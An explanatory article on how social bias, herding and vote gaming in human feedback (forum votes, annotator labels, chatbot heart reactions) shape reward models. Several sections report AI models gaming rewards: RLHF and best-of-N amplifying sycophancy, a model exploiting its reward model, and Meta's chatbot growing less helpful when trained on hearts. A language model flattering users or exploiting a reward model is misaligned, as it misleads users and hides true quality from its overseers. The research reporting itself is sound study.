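# Social bias and gaming in the human feedback that trains reward models

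## How human feedback becomes a reward, and how social motives enter it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of an AI system, for example a chatbot's answer. It learns from human judgements, such as which answer an annotator preferred, the votes under a forum post, or a user's thumbs-up. Researchers call the records of these judgements preference data. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way of fitting large language models to human preferences.

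Social motives affect how people judge quality. People favour those they know, return favours, agree with the majority and respond to flattery, and some deliberately misreport their judgements. Scientific journals and online marketplaces faced this problem long before AI developers did. When such judgements become training data, the social motives behind them can influence the reward score and, through it, the system's behaviour.

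### From a judgement to a score

Training usually runs in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Then people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good poem or a kind reply. Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

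The step from choices to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if a share p of the judges chose A, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding ten points to every score changes no probability, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

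A reward model computes each score from the text of the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. Often only one person has judged a given pair. The model then averages across similar texts, so a motive that recurs across many pairs can still affect the scores.

Much information is lost when feedback becomes a reward. An early interface at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let annotators rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss for training. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what the single number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the layout of the screen.

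### Who supplies the judgements

Paid annotators provide much of the feedback for the best-known models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Volunteers do similar work, typically for an open dataset. Users of a product give feedback as they use it: ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user picks. Public voters visit sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to compare models. Researchers also derive preferences from things a community does for other reasons, such as upvoting on Reddit or citing scientific papers.

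Social motives can enter these sources in different ways. A forum member who votes on a post may well know its author, and a scientist who cites a paper often does. An annotator who compares two machine-written answers has no human author to favour, but may want to please the user whose message the answer replies to or the supervisor who checks the work. A public voter may have a favourite company and recognise its model.

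### Social bias and gaming

A *social tie* is a relation between judge and judged that can change the judgement, such as that between a parent judging a baking contest and their child who entered it. *Reciprocity* means giving a good or bad judgement in return for one received or expected, as when two café owners give each other five stars. An *endorsement* is a visible sign of approval, such as an upvote, a citation or a "like" on a cousin's holiday photo, though the like is perhaps meant more as a greeting than as praise for the picture. *Herding* means judging as earlier judges visibly did, as when a diner chooses a full restaurant over the empty one next door. Experimenters have measured this effect by planting votes. *Gaming* means giving, buying or eliciting feedback in order to move the score, for example by offering free desserts for five-star restaurant reviews.

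Social bias and gaming differ in intention. A friend of A who sincerely finds A's answer clearer, because the voice is familiar, has a social bias but has done nothing wrong. A friend who thinks B's answer is better and votes for A's anyway is gaming. The two votes look identical in the dataset, but they need different remedies. Catching and excluding offenders helps against gaming but doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares in good faith.

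Judges can also game ratings as a group, as in a *collusion ring*, whose members secretly agree to judge one another's work favourably. Designers of voting and rating systems want *strategyproof* rules, under which no participant gains by misreporting. A plain average of scores is not strategyproof, because a judge can pull it further by exaggerating.

"Social bias" has another common meaning in this literature. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses it for reward models that lean towards the opinions of some demographic groups or towards stereotypes. That is a separate problem, which could arise even if the raters were complete strangers.

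### Twenty friends and twenty coin tosses

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, and 100 people vote. Eighty have no connection to either author and split 40 to 40. The other twenty are friends of A's author, and all vote for A. A wins 60 to 40, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if A were better and 60 out of 100 strangers preferred it, so a developer who sees only the totals cannot tell which case occurred.

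The gap depends on the friends' share of the voters. If friends make up a fraction f of the voters and everyone else splits evenly, the gap is ln((1 + f) / (1 − f)). Twenty friends among a thousand voters produce a gap of 0.04, while two hundred produce 0.41, the same as twenty among a hundred. Friends can also reverse the ranking. If 48 of the eighty strangers prefer B and 32 prefer A, the votes of twenty friends make A win 52 to 48.

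Careless voting, by contrast, shrinks a gap in expectation. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer A and a fifth of all votes are coin tosses. A's expected share is then 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 50%, or 58%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to about 0.32. If the answers were equally good, the expected gap would stay at zero. Chance can still give one answer a lead in a small sample, but that lead tends to shrink as more votes come in. The bias that friends share can create a gap between equally good answers, and collecting more votes with the same proportion of friends only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

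*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a general formula for this shift. If a fraction f of the judgements come from people whose chance of choosing A has moved by δ, the overall share choosing A moves by f × δ. (For the friends, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, so the share moves by ten points.) The paper is about annotators under stress, and in its own example a move from 50% to 53% produces a score gap of about 0.12. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and judgements within a cluster correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not enlarge it. All these numbers are illustrative. The paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, and contains no evidence that the effect has occurred in a real system.

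There is better evidence that reward models tolerate random error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping winner and loser in a random portion of the pairs. Swapping a tenth of the labels lowered the model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. This is equivalent to replacing a fifth of the labels with coin tosses, because half the tosses come out right by chance. The average score gap halved once one-sixth of the labels were wrong for a small model and about one-third for a larger one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model whose training labels were half random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing yields 0.5. With entirely random labels, it scored 0.532.

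However, the effect of labeling errors depends heavily on where they fall. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, the signal nearly vanished if the swaps were among the closest calls but stayed largely intact if the same number were among the clear cases. Loyalty to a friend plausibly changes a rater's choice more often in close calls than in clear ones, though Wu did not test friendships.

Some public datasets seem to contain many noisy labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, and 48% in SHP, a collection drawn from Reddit votes, compared with less than 4% in Nvidia's HelpSteer. A single percentage cannot separate carelessness from honest disagreement or social motives, which is the distinction that matters most for the argument here.

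### The friendship is missing from the text

The score gap in the example above belonged to one pair of answers, but a reward model has to generalise, and its only input is text. The text doesn't show that the voter and author are friends, so the model can learn the effect of the friendship only through features of the text that correlate with having friends.

Suppose the well-connected members of a forum tend to write short replies with house jargon and running jokes, and their friends vote for them. A reward model fitted to those votes will give higher scores to replies with these features. A chatbot that imitates the style will then score higher too, although nobody on the forum is its friend. Statisticians call this confounding, in which a hidden third factor, here the author's standing in the community, influences both the text and the votes, so that the effect of standing looks like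 an effect of the text. If popular and unpopular authors wrote in exactly the same way, the friends' votes would favour no feature of the text, and across a large dataset they would act much like random error.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same structure with a different hidden factor. Medical experts ask chatbots about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers. A model trained on their choices cannot separate the value of jargon from the fact that experts are the people who see it. To measure the damage, the researchers used HH-RLHF to simulate two groups of labellers, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and varied how closely each group kept to its own type of prompt. When the match was perfect, all three reward models did well on familiar combinations of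 group and prompt type but fell to just under 55% accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where chance is 50%. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved the result for every model.

Correlated features can make a reward model less accurate even without a hidden group. In their second experiment, truthful answers also tended to follow instructions well, with a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. The reward model's accuracy was 67.8% on new answers with the same pattern and 59.7% on answers where the pattern was reversed. The correlation in the full dataset behind the experiment is 0.63, so this is an ordinary condition. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of widely used reward models and found certain surface features more often in the answers people chose than in those they rejected. In experiments that isolated such features, the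 models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

This evidence shows that reward models readily learn whatever correlates with the winning answers, and a social tie that left traces in the text would correlate with them in the same way. None of it, however, shows a reward model that has learned friendships.

The cleanest protection is to assign answers to judges at random, so that friends are no more likely than strangers to vote on A. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this, but they note that much preference data comes from people who rate replies to their own prompts. Asking judges for their reasons would also help, since a label records which answer won but not why.

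*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead has the reward model score answers only on a rubric, a list of named qualities. This leaves less room for biases that depend on something outside the rubric. Still, a rubric model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma model gave positive weight to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), although the written principles that guided those preferences discourage it. The researchers therefore also fitted a version in which undesirable qualities could never receive a positive weight. This works only for faults that someone has thought to list, and jargon and running jokes would probably not be among them.

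### Why training enlarges the error

The last stage of training pushes the score up, and it has no means of pushing up only the deserved part. Under ideal conditions, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out, an extra score gap of Δr multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Take a starting model that writes in A's manner and in B's equally often, and give A's manner the friends' gap of 0.41. With λ at 1, A's manner rises to 60% of the output, which merely copies the vote. With λ at 0.2 it rises to 88%, and at 0.1 to 98%. A fifth of the voters had a motive unrelated to quality, and now nearly every answer sounds like their friend. (The values of λ are only for illustration, and real training stops short of the ideal result.)

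Some developers use the reward model without further training. They generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. If A's manner always outscores B's, however slightly, and the two are equally common, the best of four answers is in A's manner fifteen times out of sixteen.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that optimisation makes an unwanted trait more common when the starting model's answers with that trait tend to earn higher rewards than its answers without it. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if the average reward for agreeing with a user's mistake is higher than the average reward for correcting it. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model is split between agreeing and correcting, so a model that almost always corrects the user changes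 little.

They then compared the rewards that public reward models gave to agreement and correction. For each question containing a false belief, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, they generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed earned a higher average reward. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more frequent on those questions as the number of candidates grew, and rarer on the remaining questions. Optimisation therefore amplifies whatever bias the reward already has, and in their analysis that bias comes from the people who supplied the labels. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people favour answers that share their own misconceptions.

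The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is difficult but conceivable because agreement is in the text. A similar detector would not work for a friendship between a voter and an author, because the text would not show it.

A developer who watches only the reward model's score may not notice any of this. In Wu's experiments, a reward model trained with half its labels swapped selected answers that a clean reward model rated no higher than random picks. But the scores that the model trained on swapped labels gave its selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Raising a reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*, and it can happen without bad intentions.

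### What outsiders can check

Testing for the twenty friends requires a record of who voted and how they are connected to the author. Large developers publish very little such data. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies normally keep even their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI once published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but the document later disappeared from its original location. Lambert recovered a copy.

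Industry surveys also find that disclosure is limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for what they disclose, including where their human-made data and usage data come from and what instructions their data workers receive. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index added indicators and companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points. Training data was among the most opaque topics. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, rated developers' progress on sharing user feedback in 2025–2026 as moderate and noted that they had published no research on risks in how they source labour.

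Public datasets usually contain prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps. Only some include rater identities, and information about relations between raters and authors would have to come from elsewhere. An outside researcher can therefore show that a bias exists in a public dataset, or that a simulated bias passes through training. In most cases, only the company that trained a particular commercial model could establish whether such a bias shaped it.

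## Reddit and Stack Exchange votes as preference labels

Reddit is a collection of topic-based discussion forums called subreddits. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is the programming site Stack Overflow. Readers of both vote answers up or down, and each answer displays a score that is roughly its up-votes minus its down-votes. Developers can therefore build a preference comparison from two answers to the same question with different scores, without hiring an annotator. The question is the prompt, the higher-scoring answer is the winner, and the other is the loser.

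Voters on Reddit and Stack Exchange can see the author's name and the votes others have cast. They also mostly read the posts at the top of the page, where the site tends to put those with high scores. A gap between two scores can therefore come from quality, exposure, herding or votes from the author's friends.

### How votes become training pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to use such votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). High-quality human comparisons of chatbot answers are expensive, and the researchers wanted to need fewer of them. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) in three steps: first on ordinary text, then on a large body of public preference data, and last on a small set of comparisons for the task at hand. The public data came from Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia vandalism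 that editors had quickly reverted. The researchers tested this method with only 500 or 5,000 comparisons in the last step, on tasks such as choosing the better summary of a text and judging moral questions. Large models learned markedly more from those comparisons when they had first been trained on the public data. Because the comparisons come last, they can still correct some of what the model picked up from the forums.

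The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses votes as preference labels. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, both comments in a pair must reply directly to the post and have a score of at least 2 (Reddit comments start at 1). Neither may come from a moderator or the person who asked the question, which happens to exclude two kinds of author whose standing could influence voters. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) adds data from Stack Exchange and contains between one million and ten million examples.

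SHP also requires the winning comment to be the later of the two. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them. Stevens (2023) reasons in *Predicting Helpful Responses* that if the later comment won more votes despite its lower visibility, the community must have preferred it.

Suppose a question has three answers. The first appears at 9:05 and ends with 40 points, the second appears at 9:20 and ends with 60, and the third appears at 11:00 and ends with 30. SHP keeps only one pair, in which the second answer beats the first. It drops both pairs that involve the third answer, because the third may have lost only through arriving late. (One line of the dataset description states the rule the wrong way round, but the rest of the page and the data fields agree on this version.)

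The rule deals well with the head start, since the winner in every remaining pair was posted later and had less time to collect votes. It doesn't address other causes of a score gap. The pair still passes if whoever wrote the 9:20 answer asked five friends to vote for it, is well known on the forum, or borrowed the best point from the 9:05 answer.

The rule also prevents the first answer in a thread from ever winning, because no other answer came before it. If quick answers tend to be short, a reward model trained on SHP could learn to score short answers lower. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a looser control when labelling comments on Chinese news and video sites by their likes. Its unpopular examples had to be posted on the same day as the article or video, so that comments would not be labelled unpopular just because they were posted late.

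Stanford's description also warns about herding. Reddit scores are public, and a high score attracts more up-votes, so the label may differ from what independent voters would have chosen.

### What one planted vote does

The warning refers to an experiment that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published in *Science* in 2013. It covered about 100,000 comments on a social news site that resembled Reddit. They gave a random selection of new comments an up-vote or a down-vote as soon as the comments appeared. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up and raised the final rating by 25% on average. A planted down-vote had little lasting effect, because other users tended to cancel it. The site listed comments by time, not score, so the up-vote could not have worked by moving a comment to a better position. The strength of the herding also depended on whether users had marked one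 another as friends or enemies.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, one program picked the newest post and another picked a new comment under a rising post. After a delay of up to an hour, the programs randomly upvoted the item, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later they recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted the planted vote.

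Across 93,019 posts, a planted up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a planted down-vote lowered it by 5%. Most posts end with a score of 2 or less regardless of the planted vote, so a few high-scoring posts strongly influence these averages. A post with a planted up-vote was 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points than one with no planted vote.

For comments, by contrast, a planted down-vote cut the final score by 37% on average, while a planted up-vote made no clear difference on average. At that rate, if two equally good comments would each have earned 100 points, an early down-vote on one would leave it with about 63. A dataset built on votes would then record a clear preference for the other comment.

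The comment experiment deserves less trust than the post experiment. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, but the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce groups that uneven. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size. The paper's introduction also reports 128,316 comments, while its table contains 96,486. If a quarter of the comments dropped out, and more from one group than from another, the averages may not be comparable.

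Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect on posts to visibility. Reddit shows posts with higher scores to more people, and most votes on Reddit are up-votes, so a post that climbs early gains more votes even if every reader judges independently. This is not strictly herding, in which readers copy one another's votes. The distinction hardly matters for a reward model, since either process can give two equally good answers different scores. It matters a great deal for a forum, because hiding the scores would stop the copying but would not change which posts readers see.

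### Asking people who cannot see the votes

These experiments show that an early vote can change a score, but not how much ordinary scores differ from people's independent opinions. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, measured this difference with an online game. Players saw two pictures from the same subreddit, with their titles but without their scores. They chose the one they preferred, then guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The guessing was meant to make the game fun. The 2,660 players gave 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

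Most players preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to almost 90% when one picture came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half. Score differences within the top quarter were almost useless for predicting which picture players preferred.

Part of the disagreement may come from the players. If 55% of all potential viewers preferred one picture, the majority of 50 randomly chosen players would favour it only about three times in four, so even a perfect Reddit score would often look wrong. The players also disagreed strongly with each other about most pairs. However, the researchers had left out pairs in which both pictures scored below the middle of their subreddit, because testers complained that these were impossible to judge. Including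 them would probably have lowered the 68%.

Reddit scores matched the players' preferences better in small subreddits than in large ones. Visibility explains this better than friends' votes do. In a huge subreddit, a post that misses its first few votes gets buried, while most posts in a small one get a fair look. Friends' votes might be expected to distort scores more in small subreddits, where members are more likely to know one another. However, the game covered only eight subreddits, all about pictures. Laypeople can say which picture they prefer, but they may not be able to tell which answer about tenancy law is correct.

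The results support a suggestion in Stanford's description of SHP to train only on pairs in which the winner has, for example, at least twice the loser's score. For the cooking subreddit, training on fewer but clearer pairs made the model more accurate on most test pairs. Such a filter would remove many pairs decided by chance differences in timing or visibility, but not those won by a wide margin because of a lucky early vote or the author's popularity.

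### Authors, posting times and vote rings

Stack Exchange shows each author's reputation, a running total earned largely from earlier votes, next to the answer. Reddit shows a username, which is usually not a real name. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) cites an earlier model for predicting the popularity of Reddit comments in which the author's posting history and the time of posting were highly influential. Readers may be voting for the name, or people whose past comments did well may simply write better comments. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to show readers the same comment under different names.

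Asking voters about social influence is no substitute for testing it. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger describe, Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of the planted votes.

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict which of two Reddit comments has the higher score, using 45 subreddits. A reward model that saw only the text was right in 80.9% of cases, and one that also received information about time was right in 83.7%. Both were trained on data from 2022. On comments from January 2023, the text-only model's accuracy fell to 56.2% and the other model's to 68.0%. Readers' idea of a good comment is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the text-only model had more likely learned which topics and jokes were popular at the time.

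Friendship may influence votes less on Reddit than on other sites. Glenski and Weninger looked for friends by searching for pairs of users who often replied to each other, and found that more than 99.9% of comments answered someone to whom the commenter had never replied before. They call Reddit a "social non-network". This is a crude test, because friends can vote for each other without exchanging comments. On Digg, an older site of the same kind, only users with many friends could hope to get a post onto the front page, because their friends cast the first votes and the wider public saw the post only after that.

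Glenski and Weninger describe several ways people manipulate votes. In *vote brigading*, a large group agrees to vote a post up or down. In *vote nudging*, an author asks a few friends for early votes and then leaves the post to gain more on its own. Three or four early votes also protect the post against a stray down-vote. An author can instead vote down competing posts.

Nobody knows how common nudging is, and bought votes are no easier to count, because buyers and sellers both have reason to hide them. But the experiment on Reddit gives some idea of the effect of a bought vote, since a vote from a paid account should have the same effect as one from the researchers' program.

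Reddit and Stack Exchange both try to limit vote manipulation. Reddit can easily detect several accounts voting from the same IP address. When members of one subreddit link to another, they can use a special link that lets visitors read but not vote, for example to keep one baseball team's fans from downvoting posts in a rival team's subreddit. During the experiment, Reddit also blurred upvote and downvote counts to fight spam, and it later removed them from the page. Stack Exchange automatically reverses votes when one account votes for the same author many times in quick succession.

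These defences look for patterns, such as many votes for one author or from one address. Votes without an obvious pattern are much harder to catch. Over five months, Glenski and Weninger's programs cast about 129,000 artificial votes, spread at random. The researchers checked regularly whether Reddit had blocked or ignored any of the votes, and concluded that all of them had counted. A seller of votes could not spread them at random for a customer, but a few friends who occasionally vote for one another would probably be as hard to notice as the programs were.

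### Training chatbots on Reddit karma

*KARMA* (May 2026) traces the effect of votes through to the finished chatbot. (Karma is Reddit's name for the points users earn.) Scott and Roberts wanted to teach language models to "read the room", for instance to recognise when a joke is welcome. They collected about 400,000 comments under 80,000 posts from 14,000 subreddits.

Under one labelling rule, a Reddit comment counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. This adjusts for audience size, because the same score means more in a small subreddit. But the rule doesn't adjust for replies that arrive late. And because every Reddit comment starts with one point, a reply that nobody voted on still passes if the comment above it has only two points.

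A language model with one billion parameters learned to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. It was right in 71% of cases and had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used it as the reward model for six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, training each once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

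The gains were mostly small. Scores on a test of recognising humour rose for all six models in both versions, but every score, before and after training, lay between 0.48 and 0.54. After training on chat prompts, five of the six models became better at recognising the sentiment of a text, five became less toxic, and five became less sycophantic, though the change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. The exception in all three cases was LLaMA-8B, which belongs to the same family as the reward model. Scott and Roberts suspect that it could exploit the reward model's weaknesses more easily.

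They report that training on karma reduced factuality in every condition, including the one in which the chatbot never saw Reddit text, and conclude that the conflict between pleasing readers and being accurate lies in the reward itself. Their results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, support only part of the claim. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better.

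| Model | Before training | After chat prompts | After Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after training on chat prompts. After training on Reddit prompts, the two Falcon models and LLaMA became less truthful, but the three Pythia models improved. That improvement may not be real, because Pythia-1B and Pythia-70M ended with nearly identical scores even though Pythia-1B is about 14 times as large. Training could have damaged both in the same way.

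The six falls after chat prompts are consistent enough to take seriously, but they can't be attributed to karma, because the study has no comparison in which the same models were trained on the same prompts with a different reward. Reinforcement learning can damage a model whatever it rewards. Scott and Roberts address this by testing general knowledge. Those scores also fell in every case, but by no more than 0.03, which makes broad forgetting a less likely cause. That still doesn't show that Reddit's voters prefer falsehoods. SHP's creators say only that the comment Reddit prefers is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources.

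### Better predictions of votes do not guarantee better training

Scott and Roberts also built a second reward model that received the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting. It predicted karma better, with an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.75, but gave worse results when used to train Falcon-1B, which became more toxic and more sycophantic than it had been before any fine-tuning, and slightly worse at recognising humour. Pythia-1B did worse on humour and stereotypes when trained with the second reward model than with the first, but better on toxicity and sycophancy.

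They explain the result as shortcut learning. If the subreddit and posting time already predict much of the score, training puts less pressure on the reward model to learn what makes a reply good. Another possible explanation is that the reward model had learned to rely on this information, which ordinary chat prompts lack. The experiment used only two small models and had mixed results for one of them, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

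It also cannot show how social ties affect votes. Scott and Roberts removed the authors' names from both versions, but the names may still have influenced the votes, as with the forum members and their running jokes.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also found that a model can be better at predicting preferences but worse at training other models. A large model learned to predict which of two stories, written by Reddit users to the same prompt, had won more votes. It agreed with 79% of the labels it had not seen. It then labelled story pairs to train smaller models, the judges, which in turn trained other models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict reproduced the large model's labels more accurately than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writers trained by the reasoning judges reached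 a lower peak rating from the large model than those trained by the other judges.

The large model had learned only from votes, and no human readers checked the final stories. When a different AI judge compared some of them, the writers trained by the immediate judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a writer began with the same line. Votes on pairs of stories can hardly prevent this repetition, because a Reddit reader may well like an opening that is new to them, and their vote doesn't reflect how they would feel about reading it for the hundredth time.

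### The case for votes

Votes are cheap and plentiful. *KARMA* used public data without paying for annotation, and all its experiments together took 20 hours on a data-centre GPU.

People who vote on an answer also chose to read it, often because they wanted the information. Li and colleagues argue that paid annotators may give the respectable response instead of the honest one. For example, an annotator comparing two suggestions for a relaxing evening may choose the nature documentary over the reality show they would actually watch. Forum voters have less reason to try to impress anyone.

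Voters are an unrepresentative sample. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about nine in ten users of sites like Reddit only view content. SHP's creators also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from rich, Western, English-speaking countries.

The strongest evidence that votes reflect more than local loyalties is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained three reward models, each on 800,000 pairs from a single site: Stack Exchange, Reddit or the general question-and-answer site Quora. They then tested how well each model predicted the choices of people comparing anonymous chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. The Stack Exchange model was right in 62.8% of cases, the Quora model in 60.2% and the Reddit model in 55.1%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did as well as the one trained on all Stack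 Exchange topics.

The Arena voters did not know which system had written an answer and had no ties to the authors on Stack Exchange, so a reward model that had learned only which authors the mathematicians like could not have predicted their choices. Still, 62.8% is not far above chance, and the comparison does not show why Stack Exchange did better than Reddit. The two sites' users ask different questions and expect different answers, and Reddit's voters may reward jokes that are of little use to a chatbot.

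Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. With more data, the models became steadily better at spotting answers that contained deliberate errors or missed the question. The larger models also improved on many tests with known correct answers. Predictions of people's subjective preferences showed no such trend. The researchers suggest that some tests of subjective preference favour longer or richer answers, whereas style affected their models' scores less as training went on.

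As in Anthropic's recipe, the votes worked best as a first stage of training, before the models were trained on human comparisons. This first stage improved many results by more than 5%, and it helped most when there were few comparisons. In Qwen's own chatbot training, it raised scores on the company's internal tests by 4 to 8%.

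## Reaction buttons in chatbots: Meta's Love reward model and the GPT-4o update

Many chatbots let people react to a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Reacting takes only a second, so a popular product can collect enough reactions to train a reward model. Unlike forum voters, these users don't see earlier votes and aren't judging posts by their friends, so herding and ordinary favouritism play little part. But the reply is addressed to the person judging it, and it often comments on their opinions, work or feelings.

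### From hearts to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions, which Meta calls Love reactions. Users leave one by pressing and holding a reply and picking the heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot that first day, but it can't rule out that cheerful people both give more hearts and come back more often.

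The researchers labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A 0 is weak evidence of a reply's quality, because someone who asks how long to boil an egg and closes the app without reacting produces a 0 whether the answer was right or wrong. Hearts are also so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting 0. The researchers therefore oversampled replies with hearts to make up a tenth of a dataset of one million examples. At the usual rate, 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages.

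Each example contained the reply, the message it answered and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters was trained on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, this method doesn't compare two replies to the same message, so it is harder to tell whether the user liked the reply or the whole conversation. To test the effect, the researchers kept only one answer from each pair in Anthropic's public comparisons, labelled as accepted or rejected, and accuracy fell by only 3%. However, Anthropic's annotators had been asked to judge the answers, whereas a heart may be a reaction to something else.

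The finished reward model predicted hearts well. It had an AUC of 0.85 on new conversations, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the low scores for refusals.

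In the last step, Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. One scored helpfulness and was based on annotators' comparisons, one scored safety, and the third was the Love reward model. Each had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to every prompt, and training reinforced the best one. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety throughout, while the weight for Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

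### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting chatbots. The heart counts come from this test, while the helpfulness and safety results come from fixed sets of prompts.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
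| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length.

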